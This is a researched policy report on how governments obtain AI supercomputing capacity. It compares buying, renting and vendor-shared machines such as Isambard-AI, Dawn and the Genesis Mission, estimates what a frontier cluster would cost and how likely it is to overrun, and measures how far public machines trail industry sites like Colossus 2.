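|---|---|---|
| Tender opened | April 2018 | September 2023 |
| Supplier chosen | May 2019 | October 2023 |
| Main hardware in place | Late 2021 | By June 2025 |
| Open to users | April 2023 | August 2025 |

Bristol could legally hold a two-week competition for a contract of this size because suppliers had already competed for places on a "framework", a list of approved suppliers with standard terms that a group of universities set up in 2021. Bristol needed to invite only the firms on the framework's supercomputing list. The universities had estimated that all purchases under the framework would total £500 million, and this one computer accounted for more than a third of that. A frontier machine costing billions would far exceed the estimate and need its own tender.

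The hardware was also close to a standard product, so Bristol did not have to wait for new technology to be developed. Nvidia was already making the chips, and HPE's cabinets and network were the same type as those in Frontier.

HPE supplied Isambard-AI's data centre as factory-made modules instead of a conventional building, and cranes lowered them onto a concrete base in a car park (Alam, Moore and colleagues, 2025, *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*). Contractors could prepare the ground while HPE assembled the computer elsewhere. The cabinets came from HPE's factory in Czechia and went into the hall in 48 hours, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*.

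HPE also knew the site, because it was already installing a smaller machine, Isambard 3, there. The first 168 AI chips shared a module with that machine and came online within four months of the contract. The same team then built the second phase, with 5,280 chips, and could apply what it had just learned. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) adds that suppliers joined the design work early and that parts of the project ran in parallel.

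The slowest steps were those Bristol and HPE could not control. Bringing more than four megawatts of power to the site depended on local authorities, and some permissions took longer than the team expected. Putting an expensive computer in a car park also raised insurance questions, and the team had to redesign some of its security as a result. Alam and colleagues think the modular approach can be scaled up, but only if power, water and data connections grow with it. A site 20 times the size would have even more difficulty with the electricity grid.

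London Economics, a consultancy, reviewed the British programme under a government contract worth about £265,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025). Its November 2026 evaluation called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with government infrastructure projects, which typically take several years, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* puts the norm for such machines at three to five years.

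Isambard-AI opened about a year later than originally promised, though it was still delivered much faster than Aurora or Frontier. In November 2023, HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023) gave summer 2024 as the delivery date. But builders were only starting work on the main site on 3 June 2024, when it was still a car park with Isambard 3 in it, according to the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025).

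The haste probably also got Bristol a worse deal, because with one bidder and two weeks it had little leverage in negotiations. The government's budget calendar can create the same pressure after the design is settled. Later, the University of Bristol hired a construction company without competition because government money arrived in December 2025 and the work had to be complete by the end of March.

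The University of Cambridge got the first phase of its AI machine, Dawn, faster still and with less public money. Intel and Dell offered to pay for all of it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*, and it went into a ten-year-old data centre that the university had designed with water cooling in mind. Dawn was in place by November 2023, but this followed two years of joint design work, according to *UK's fastest AI supercomputer designed by Dell and Intel now operational* (Brady, 2024), so the full timetable was longer than it appeared.

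Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Paul Calleja, who runs research computing at Cambridge, argued that Nvidia was locking customers in and that Britain should spend about a third of its hardware money on helping Nvidia's competitors grow. Intel's programming tools also let users write code that runs on other makers' chips. The gift gave Intel a way to get researchers using a product that few people had tried.

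The chips in Dawn belong to the same family as Aurora's, and Intel stopped offering them for new machines in 2024. Cambridge had hoped for a second phase that year with ten times the power, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge, Intel and Dell join forces on UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, but the new government shelved the money for it. The vendor's support had covered a first machine but could not guarantee a second, and Cambridge's users had adapted their software to Intel's GPUs with no obvious successor to run it on.

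### Donated time and rented capacity

A government can also provide computing without buying a machine. For America's NAIRR pilot, which opened in January 2024, Nvidia offered support it valued at $30 million, mostly time on its cloud service, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. A researcher applies to the programme, reviewers assess the project, and the programme matches it with a donor's service or a federal machine.

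Donated cloud credits provide computing time quickly, since the computers are already running, but the donor decides how much to give and when to stop. Credits are also worth less than their stated value, because companies calculate it at their own prices, which are higher than what it costs them to run a machine that would otherwise stand idle. A team that has set up its data and software on one company's cloud may well become a paying customer when the credits run out, which helps explain why companies give them away.

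Renting gives a government firmer rights because it has a contract. It can pay by the hour or reserve a block of machines for a year or more at a lower rate. Britain seems to be moving toward renting computers in addition to owning them. In July 2026, officials added a "cloud access call" to the guidance for the national programme, *AI Research Resource* (2026).

Small amounts of computing power are easy to rent, but a frontier cluster is harder. Lockwood quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling investors that the company turns away customers who want plain GPUs to train their own models, because demand from people using finished models is so high. A government that wanted 100,000 connected chips would compete with the cloud company's own products and with AI developers that sign multi-year contracts. The provider would probably have to build a new site, in which case renting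 would take about as long as buying.

### Machines that companies help to pay for

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a set of computers that fall somewhere between a purchase and a gift. At Oak Ridge, AMD and its partners would supply Lux, an AI cluster due early in 2026, and the chips for a second computer, Discovery. The department said public and private investment in the two would total about $1 billion. At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle would supply Equinox, due in the first half of 2026 with 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000.

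Under the basic terms of the Oak Ridge partnership, as an official described them, the department hosts the machines, the companies provide the hardware and much of the capital, and the two sides share the computing time. The companies gain a site with power, cooling and expert staff, which is now often harder to find than money, and the laboratory gets a machine in months instead of years. Discovery fits this description least well because it was procured through Oak Ridge's ordinary tender.

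The announcements did not give the division of time, which is the most important term of such a deal. If a company has half of Solstice, the public has the equivalent of 50,000 chips, ten times what the whole NAIRR supplied by Nagar and Eaves's estimate. If the company can also claim the machine whenever it is launching a product, researchers get something closer to whatever time the company doesn't need. A laboratory would also need rules for conflicts, such as when its scientists want to use a company's machine to test a competitor's model.

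The EU's AI gigafactories would share machines on a larger scale and under more formal rules, with governments getting about a third of the computing time. When the Commission asked for informal proposals in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, although it planned to support only about five. The response shows plenty of interest from private investors, but the proposals took little effort to write and didn't commit anyone to build.

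The consortium behind each site would have to sell the other two-thirds of the capacity to earn back several billion euros. It would also pay the running costs, which protects taxpayers if electricity prices rise. But if too few European companies want the capacity, the consortium may look for customers elsewhere or ask governments for more help. The public partners would then find it hard to use their veto over sensitive foreign deals, because blocking a large customer could bankrupt the site their researchers depend on.

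### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the US government's main programme for AI in science, combines nearly all of these methods. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order directed the department to build a shared platform from its own supercomputers and secure commercial clouds, and to look for more computing capacity among industry partners.

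According to Burt, a consortium set up to support the mission had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. That month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said federal commitments exceeded $5 billion, and the department named the first 278 projects. The mission's goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid and designing weapons faster.

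The $5 billion covers the expansion of the mission as a whole, and Burt gives no separate figure for machines. The computers that the state clearly owns and can offer, such as Frontier and Aurora, existed before the mission began. Discovery will be a new public machine, but Oak Ridge opened the tender for it 16 months before the executive order. Lux, Equinox and Solstice depend on companies' hardware and capital. The mission itself may therefore have paid for quite little new, state-owned computing.

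Company contributions are modest too. Microsoft promised $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, those credits would buy 16 million GPU-hours, or about 600 GPUs running continuously for three years, while Argonne alone expects to have more than 100,000 GPUs.

### Buying, renting and sharing compared

Renting is fastest for small needs and often takes days or weeks. Vendor-shared machines can be nearly as quick when the laboratory has power to spare. Judging by Bristol, a government should allow about two years to buy an existing product. It should allow five for a machine built from the next generation of chips. These differences shrink as the cluster grows, because nobody keeps 100,000 accelerators and the electricity to run them in reserve. Any route to frontier scale therefore includes finding a site and connecting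 it to the grid.

Ownership gives a government the most control over how a machine is used. An owner can change who gets time, clear the whole machine for an urgent project, or turn it off, while a renter can do only what the contract and the provider's terms of service allow. Sharing a machine is a particular problem for frontier training. A government entitled to a third of a gigafactory could use a third of the chips all year, but could not use all of them for four months unless its partners agreed to stop their own work. A guaranteed third would work well for thousands of smaller research jobs.

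Control also depends on who can cut off the service. Olson (2026) recalls in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that the American government briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. A similar order could apply to computing time rented from an American cloud company. The best argument for owning the 5,448 chips in a car park near Bristol is that they would be much harder to switch off.

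But an owner still depends on the vendor for spare parts, software updates and the next machine, and as Dawn's users found, vendors can drop a product line. Renters can move to newer chips when their contract ends, if their software runs on them. A government with several machines can limit its dependence by buying from different suppliers, as Calleja recommended and as Japan did in the design of K. This sacrifices some scale, because a single training run works best on thousands of identical chips, and it requires programmers to support more than one system.

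A government should save money by owning a supercomputer if it can keep the machine busy, but would do better to rent if it expects long quiet periods. Alam, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*, the slides that accompany the Bristol paper, put the total investment in Isambard-AI at more than £300 million over five years. That comes to about £1.26 ($1.70) per GPU-hour if all the chips run without a break. At 70% use it rises to about $2.40, which is within the $2–4 an hour that cloud companies commonly charged for an H100 in 2025.

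## Cost overruns, and what a frontier machine would cost

Any comparison of owning with renting assumes that the owner pays roughly the price it first expected. Buyers of public supercomputers usually do, though the machine often arrives late. Builders of particle colliders and fusion reactors have mostly paid much more and waited longer. A government planning a frontier machine needs to know whether its project would be more like a supercomputer or more like a collider or reactor.

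### Supercomputers keep to their price better than their schedule

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress, audited the purchase of El Capitan, the weapons programme's exascale computer at Lawrence Livermore, while it was still under way. GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021) put the price at $600 million, with full deployment due by March 2024. In June 2024, a brochure from the Exascale Computing Project (2024) still listed the machine as "coming online in 2025". El Capitan topped the world ranking in November 2024, and its price at completion was still about $600 million.

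GAO criticised how the weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had reached that price. It found that the agency had decided to buy a supercomputer before comparing the alternatives, that the contractor running the purchase had also done the comparison, and that the cost estimates were incomplete. The price also excluded upgrades to the computing centre's power and cooling, which the NNSA carried out under a separate construction project. So the price held partly because it covered only the work that a vendor could quote for.

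Software was also billed separately, and it cost more. The Exascale Computing Project paid for scientific programs and programming tools for the new machines. Its director, Diachin (2024), reported in *DOE Exascale Computing Project* that the team finished "on time, under budget" at a total cost of $1,812.3 million, three times the price of El Capitan. The project's main test was to make at least six of 11 chosen scientific programs 50 times more powerful than at the start, and nine passed that mark.

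The claim is fair, but the Department of Energy did not set that budget and schedule until June 2019, about three years after the work began, when the managers knew much more about the job. They also changed the plan 366 times after that. Two of the changes were three-month extensions, made because the exascale machines were not ready for the programmers. The extensions cost about $58 million by Diachin's figures. A late computer can therefore cost the public money even when its price is fixed, because the government still has to pay the people waiting for it.

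Kothe (2025), who ran the project before Diachin, thinks the department's rules for construction projects were a poor fit for research. He complains of too much reporting and too many meetings, and says managers treated a 2016 statement of need as "Commandments". Those rules probably helped to control the budget, but an AI project that fixed its goals so firmly would be training the wrong kind of model within a couple of years.

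The weapons agency's other projects are a useful comparison because they fall under the same department and go through the same approval stages. The combined overruns on its major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delays rose from nine years to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). One of the worst increases was for the main building of a uranium plant in Tennessee, which went from about $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion and will open six years late, according to the engineering magazine ENR. More overruns and delays may follow, because GAO found that eight of 12 projects without a fixed budget were on hold, had design problems or changes, or were still being assessed for how these would affect costs.

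So one agency bought a computer for about the agreed price but went far over budget on buildings. This is most likely because a computer maker has built similar racks before and can accept a fixed price, while nobody has built that particular uranium plant. Suppliers also absorb some of the losses when a computer goes wrong, as Intel did with Aurora. Only a handful of exascale machines have been built, so this pattern may not always hold.

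### Why science projects overrun

The four projects below were all the first of their kind, at least in scale. Two are particle accelerators, the Super Collider in Texas and CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the EU and six other partners are building in southern France. The Human Genome Project sequenced most of human DNA.

| Project | First estimate | Final or latest cost | Schedule |
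|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | $4.4 billion (1987) | Over $11 billion forecast, about $2 billion spent | Cancelled October 1993 |
| LHC | CHF 2.6 billion for the machine, without staff (1996) | About CHF 3.8 billion, on a somewhat wider definition | Due 2005, first beam 2008 |
| ITER | About €5 billion (2006) | More than €20 billion | Due 2016, now 2034 |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion (1990) | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Due 2005, finished April 2003 |

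The Super Collider's first estimate came before the government had chosen a site or finished designing the magnets. Engineers later widened the magnets' opening from four centimetres to five because they worried that the particle beam would be unstable in the narrower one. The ring needed thousands of these magnets, so the change affected most of the budget. By 1991 the official estimate was $8.25 billion. ITER's partners made a similar mistake in 2006, when they signed their agreement before the design was ready for manufacture.

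ITER also suffers because its members make most of their contributions in kind, as finished parts instead of money. Several members wanted their own industry to learn to make the difficult parts, so the work on some of them was split between countries. South Korea and Europe both made sections of the reactor's steel vessel, for example, and some sections arrived too far out of shape to weld together without repairs. The central organisation could not simply switch to a better supplier. In-kind contributions also hide the total cost, because each member pays its own factories at its own prices. The US Department of Energy once estimated the full cost at $65 billion, a figure ITER's managers disputed.

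Countries building a shared AI cluster could avoid most of this by pooling cash and buying identical chips. But they would be tempted to let each member contribute its own building, power supply or home-grown processor instead.

First budgets also tend to be low because higher ones might not win approval. The Super Collider's supporters counted on foreign governments for more than $1 billion, but very little of it came. CERN's members approved the LHC with no reserve for surprises, at the same meeting where they cut their contributions. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about CHF 480 million, or 18%, more than planned. CERN had to cut other research, borrow from the European Investment Bank and delay the opening. Nine days after the first beam in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and shut the machine down for more than a year.

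The LHC's cost overrun was still far smaller than ITER's. CERN built the LHC in a tunnel it already had, and an experienced central staff controlled most of the money.

Yearly funding does harm more slowly, by stretching out the schedule. A large project employs thousands of people whether or not it can afford parts that year, so a lower annual budget means paying them for longer. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to reduce the Super Collider's annual cost by adding about three years to the schedule, which would have raised the total by around $2 billion. Congress then faced an even higher total cost and ended the project.

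The Human Genome Project is the exception, and its success had little to do with how familiar the work was. Laboratories in several countries could each sequence their own stretch of DNA, so a delay at one did not stop the others. The sequencing machines became much cheaper and faster during the project. From 1998, competition from a private company, Celera, also pushed the public laboratories to work faster. The project could declare success with about 8% of the genome still missing, whereas ITER can't do any useful fusion with an incomplete reactor. Other scientists finished the missing stretches, which were mostly repetitive, in 2022.

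### How often large projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher on project management, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun, after inflation, was 1% for solar farms, 8% for power lines, 13% for wind farms, 62% for buildings, 73% for IT projects and 120% for nuclear power stations. Flyvbjerg thinks the best performers are modular, meaning that their builders repeat one small unit many times and get better at it.

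He recommends that planners start from the average for their type of project and adjust it only for strong reasons, since nearly every team believes its own case is special. This is sensible advice, but an average can mislead. In the IT group, 18% of projects overran by more than half, and their overruns averaged 447%. Those projects account for the group's entire 73% average overrun, so the other 82% must have finished slightly under budget on average. An IT project is therefore more likely to cost about what its planners expected than to overrun by 73%, but it also carries a serious risk of a very large overrun.

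Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, challenged Flyvbjerg's figures in 2018. They argued that he measures overruns from too early a point, the decision to build, when the design is still rough. Overruns look much smaller when measured from the date the owner signs a contract. The two researchers also object that he treats changes in what the owner wants as errors in the estimate. Most of the data is private, so outsiders can't check how he chose or classified the projects.

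The objection about dates is right for judging a contractor, who can't be blamed for an estimate that someone else guessed years earlier. But a parliament has to decide using that early estimate, so Flyvbjerg's starting point is better for deciding how much money a government should set aside. The Exascale Computing Project would probably look worse if measured from that point.

### What kind of project is an AI data centre?

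The computer itself is close to a solar farm in Flyvbjerg's terms, because its owner buys tens of thousands of identical racks and can start using the first ones while builders are still working on the next hall. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) expanded its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company filings, reports in *Colossus 2* that the site opened with about 110,000 chips in October 2025, added a second block of the same size by April 2026, and added at least 220,000 more chips by June.

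The building and power supply are riskier. A large site may need as much electricity as a city, and the owner has to either get it from a grid company, whose schedule it doesn't control, or generate it on site. Epoch AI notes that SpaceXAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A government would find it awkward to seek out lenient regulators in the same way.

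Nobody outside the companies knows how often their sites go over budget. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its cost figures come from multiplying a site's power by a standard price, so they can't reveal an overrun. There is better evidence on delays. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt in February 2026, Meta's Prometheus in May, and OpenAI's Abilene site in July. Judging by Epoch's later estimates, Colossus 2 was two to four months late and Abilene about four, while Prometheus was probably still just short of one gigawatt at the end of November 2026. These were an outsider's forecasts and not the companies' promises, but they suggest delays of months, compared with years for the uranium plant or ITER.

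Owners of AI data centres also usually decide to enlarge them before the first phase is finished, so the original budget is a poor guide to the total cost. Companies can do this because they decide quickly and can borrow. A government would have to go back to its treasury or parliament for each expansion, which is how the Super Collider got into trouble.

An AI data centre can be treated as a supercomputer purchase plus an ordinary large construction project. Epoch AI's standard price is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. If the hardware comes in on budget and the rest overruns by 62%, the average for buildings, the whole project costs about 20% more than planned.

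Two things could make a government's project worse than that. First, the strict physical security that Belfield wants would make the site more like a weapons facility, and so more like the uranium plant. Second, the fixed prices that protected buyers of earlier supercomputers may not be available. Vendors accepted them on orders of a few hundred million dollars, partly for the prestige and the research money. A chip maker with a queue of private customers has little reason to promise to compensate a government for late delivery of a $17 billion order.

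### The price of a frontier machine

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that Colossus, xAI's first large cluster, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion worth of hardware in March 2025. That is $35,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network but not the building or power plant. Pilz and colleagues expect their hardware cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases.

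In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site was Meta's Prometheus, with the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. At $35,000 per H100, the hardware for a machine of that size would cost $26.6 billion. The size is uncertain, since Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the site at only 536,000 in October. But 760,000 is still a fair target for the frontier in 2026, since Colossus 2, now the largest site, has reached 1.475 million by Epoch AI's count.

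Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the hardware bill would fall to about $16.7 billion over the 14 months from March 2025 to May 2026. It may fall by less, because the trend covers only chips and not the cables and servers around them, and because the improvement comes in jumps when a new generation goes on sale.

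The cost can also be estimated from the standard price per gigawatt. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, equipment with the computing power of 760,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts. The servers and network would cost $16.8 billion, almost exactly the same as under the first method. Both methods use the same group's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The second method also gives a cost of $7.8 billion for the land, buildings and utilities.

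The running costs in the table below are based on the assumptions in the CERN for AI proposal by Juijn and colleagues: 3,000 staff at €500,000 a year each, electricity at seven cents per kilowatt-hour, and €1 billion over three years for maintenance and everything else. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $16.8 billion |
| Land, buildings and utilities | $7.8 billion |
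| Running costs for three years | $7.7 billion |
| Total for three years | $32.3 billion |
| Replacing the hardware every four to five years | $3.4–4.2 billion a year |

Over ten years, with hardware replacements and the same running costs, the programme would cost between $67 billion and $84 billion at today's prices. The range is wide because a four-year cycle needs two replacements in that time and a five-year cycle needs only one. If the present trend continues, a replacement bought after four years would be about five times as powerful for the same money. A government could spend far less by only matching the original machine's computing power, but the replacement would no longer be a frontier machine.

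A 50% overrun on the whole initial investment would add $12.3 billion and bring the three-year total to $44.6 billion. A 50% overrun on only the land, buildings and utilities would add $3.9 billion. If the government had a fixed budget, a 50% overrun on the whole investment would instead shrink the machine from 760,000 H100-equivalents to about 507,000.

Delay can be just as expensive. Suppose the chips have arrived but the power connection is a year late. By the time the machine starts, the same computing power would cost a third less to buy new, so the government has lost about $5.5 billion in value, more than it would lose from the 50% overrun on the land, buildings and utilities. Physics laboratories could reasonably accept late machines in return for a firm price, but a government competing at the frontier should pay extra to finish the power supply early, and order the chips only when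 it is sure it can switch them on.

### Whether the CERN for AI budget is enough

The itemised costs behind the €30–35 billion request by Juijn and colleagues total €31.5 billion over three years: €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, €5 billion for the network, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations.

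Each superchip contains two GPUs, so the plan calls for 400,000 GPUs, with the computing power of roughly a million H100s. That was a good guess in 2024 at what the frontier would look like in 2026. The total would equal the Abilene site, which was the second largest in the world in November. But the proposal allows for up to five campuses, and if the GPUs were split evenly among five, each campus would be about the size of Colossus in March 2025.

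Electricity is the weak point of the proposal by Juijn and colleagues, which seems to budget for the full machine's electricity but for only about half of the buildings. The planned buildings can power 470 megawatts of equipment. The first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, which are of the same type, needed 239 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, and at that rate 400,000 would need about 870. The proposal's energy budget of €1.5 billion, at seven cents per kilowatt-hour, would also run more than 800 megawatts for three years.

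At the standard price per gigawatt, 870 megawatts would cost $33 billion to build, or nearly €29 billion, compared with the €24.5 billion in the proposal. The three-year total would be about €36 billion, just above the top of the requested range, so the request was close to right for a project in which nothing goes wrong. A 50% overrun on construction and hardware would raise the total to about €50 billion.

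The breakdown has no line for contingencies. Even if 470 megawatts were enough, the gap between €31.5 billion and €35 billion would cover a 50% overrun on the buildings and almost nothing else. The LHC also lacked reserves at the start, but CERN could borrow against decades of future contributions. A new institution with three years of funding would find it harder to get a loan.

The three-year period also ends just before the first big replacement bill. The proposal allots €18 billion to chips and networks, and replacing them every four or five years would cost an average of €3.6–4.5 billion a year. Staff, energy and other operations would bring members' total to roughly €6–7 billion a year for as long as they wanted a leading machine. Juijn and colleagues suggest that, if the research fails, the institution could recover most of the investment by renting its clusters to companies and universities.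 It could recover some, but the rent would fall as newer chips came on the market.

American companies already spend this much on single sites. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had cost about $39 billion by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will cost $78 billion and have the computing power of more than five million H100s by the end of 2029. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI computing reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. The five biggest spenders were on course to be investing more than their businesses brought in by the third quarter, so they increasingly depend on lenders. If investors became less willing to fund this spending, a public programme with steady funding could narrow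 the gap and would probably pay less for its chips.

Britain spent about £250 million on the first stage of the AI Research Resource and has pledged more than £1 billion to expand it. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power, £1 billion would buy the equivalent of about 42,000 H100s, including the buildings. That is nearly eight times the number of chips in Isambard-AI, but only about 3% of Colossus 2's computing power.

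## Whether public machines keep pace with industry

Until a few years ago, governments owned nearly all of the world's fastest computers. In 1997 ASCI Red, a machine used for nuclear weapons research at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, topped the world ranking at just over a trillion operations a second. Japan's Earth Simulator, which modelled the climate, held first place from 2002 to 2004. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed a thousand trillion operations a second in 2008.

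Weapons designers and climate scientists can use almost any amount of computing, because a finer simulation needs many times more calculations. Most companies couldn't earn enough from a bigger machine to justify buying one. A carmaker needed a fast computer to simulate crashes, but not the fastest in the world.

AI gave companies a reason to outspend governments on supercomputers. According to Pilz and colleagues, larger machines produced more capable models, the models attracted users and investors, and the money from both paid for still larger machines. Weapons laboratories have no comparable source of income.

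Industry took the lead from government in AI supercomputing around the end of 2023. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had the leading AI supercomputer in June 2019 with Summit, and again in June 2023 with Frontier, which had the power of about 14,600 H100s. Microsoft's Eagle nearly matched Frontier that November with 14,400 H100s, and by June 2024 Meta was well ahead of both with 24,576.

El Capitan could have put a public machine back in the lead for a while. It has the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, so it would have been the largest known AI supercomputer if Livermore had fully deployed it by March 2024, as planned. It appeared in the world ranking that November, two months after xAI opened Colossus with 100,000 chips.

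Public machines have improved mainly because chips have improved. El Capitan has 1.6 times as many accelerators as Summit and cost about three times as much. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had seven times as many accelerators as Summit, and its hardware cost 35 times as much.

### Who owns the computing power

Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time, then used a language model to pick out names and chip counts and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on company announcements and the world ranking. To qualify, a system needed suitable chips on one campus and, when it opened, at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system.

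In this dataset, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The computing power of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, and that of the leading public machines by a factor of 1.9. At those rates, the ratio between the two doubles about every two years.

Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives a public growth rate of 1.8 on its website. That rate is for the combined computing power of all public machines, whereas the 1.9 is for only the largest ones. (The private rate is 2.7 by either measure.) The growth rates for the totals are consistent with the ownership shares. If private computing power starts at two-thirds of the public total and the ratio rises by half each year, it reaches almost nine times the public total after six years and four months. Epoch AI's ownership figures for May 2025 are 80% private, 9% public and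 11% mixed.

The 80% private share is imprecise because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 69% to 87%. The real share is probably higher than 80%, though, because governments publicise their machines and companies often hide theirs.

Chip sales provide a partial check because they don't depend on owners' announcements. Epoch AI estimates from these sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

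Governments have responded by announcing more projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more government-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. These projects may not raise governments' share of the world's AI computing capacity, because everyone else is building too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, a government that doubled its own capacity each year would still have a shrinking share.

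### The largest sites since 2024

The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site at that time was a Google site in Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus reached 200,000 in February 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 300,000 that June, and Meta's Prometheus reached about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for Prometheus, so the largest site that spring may have been New Carlisle, which had about 690,000 from March.

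Colossus 2 then overtook both. Epoch AI's overview in late November 2026 put it at 1.112 million, just ahead of OpenAI's Abilene site at 1.019 million. Epoch AI's separate page on Colossus 2 gives 1.475 million. The comparisons here use the lower figure, so they may understate the gap by a quarter.

The seven-month figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten observations, all of them estimates. When Epoch AI randomly varied those estimates 1,000 times, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, with a central estimate of 3.3.

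### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, gives a very different impression. The top five places in its November 2026 list went to China's LineShine, machines at three American national laboratories, and Germany's JUPITER. Neither Colossus 2 nor Prometheus was in the top ten.

The TOP500, published twice a year since 1993, ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit numbers, a test called Linpack. Linpack is a reasonable guide to how well a machine will run many physics simulations but a poor one for AI, because chip makers have improved low-precision speeds much faster than 64-bit speeds. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Fugaku, a Japanese public machine without GPUs. Eagle is only about 1.3 times as fast on Linpack, but nearly seven times as fast in the 8-bit arithmetic that some AI work uses.

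Owners also have to enter their machines in the list themselves. A company would have to take a cluster off paying work to run the test, and competitors would learn the cluster's size from the result. Chinese owners mostly stopped taking part in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. The list therefore mainly covers public and academic machines, plus those of companies that want the publicity.

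As a record of those machines, the November TOP500 list is bad news for public computing. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the list had 27 new systems, 5.4% of the total and the fewest in its history. At that rate, replacing all 500 systems would take more than nine years, since the list comes out every six months. The ten leading systems were the same as in June (TOP500, 2026).

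*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the slowdown to AI data centres, which are buying the new hardware. This is plausible, but public buyers may also be keeping their machines longer for unrelated reasons, and the list doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How far behind the public machines are

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. By that method, El Capitan counts as 44,000 H100s and JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, as 24,000. Isambard-AI uses the same type of chip as JUPITER, so its 5,448 chips count as about 5,400 H100s.

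LineShine is harder to convert because it has only CPUs and lacks the special circuits that make AI chips fast at low precision. It leads the TOP500 with 2.198 exaflops on Linpack. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan at 1.809 and JUPITER at 1.000. But on a version of the test that allows less precise numbers, LineShine scored 7.92 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan scored 16.7 on that test, according to a Russian trade press article, Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

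If LineShine were also 47% as fast as El Capitan in AI work, it would equal about 21,000 H100s. Dividing its score by an H100's top 16-bit speed gives only 8,000, which is probably too low because no machine reaches its top speed on a real test.

| Public machine | H100-equivalents | How many times larger Colossus 2 is |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (United States) | 44,000 | 25 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 | 46 |
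| LineShine (China) | 8,000–21,000 | 53–139 |
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 5,400 | 204 |

In March 2025 the largest private machine was only about 4.5 times the size of El Capitan. The four public machines together now have at most 0.6% of the world capacity that Stanford HAI estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, spread over several sites.

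The table compares the machines only for AI work. El Capitan would do much better at simulating a nuclear weapon, because it is fast in 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has cut back in some of its newest AI chips. Livermore bought the machine it needed, and it would be unfair to call the purchase a failure because xAI later bought something larger for another purpose.

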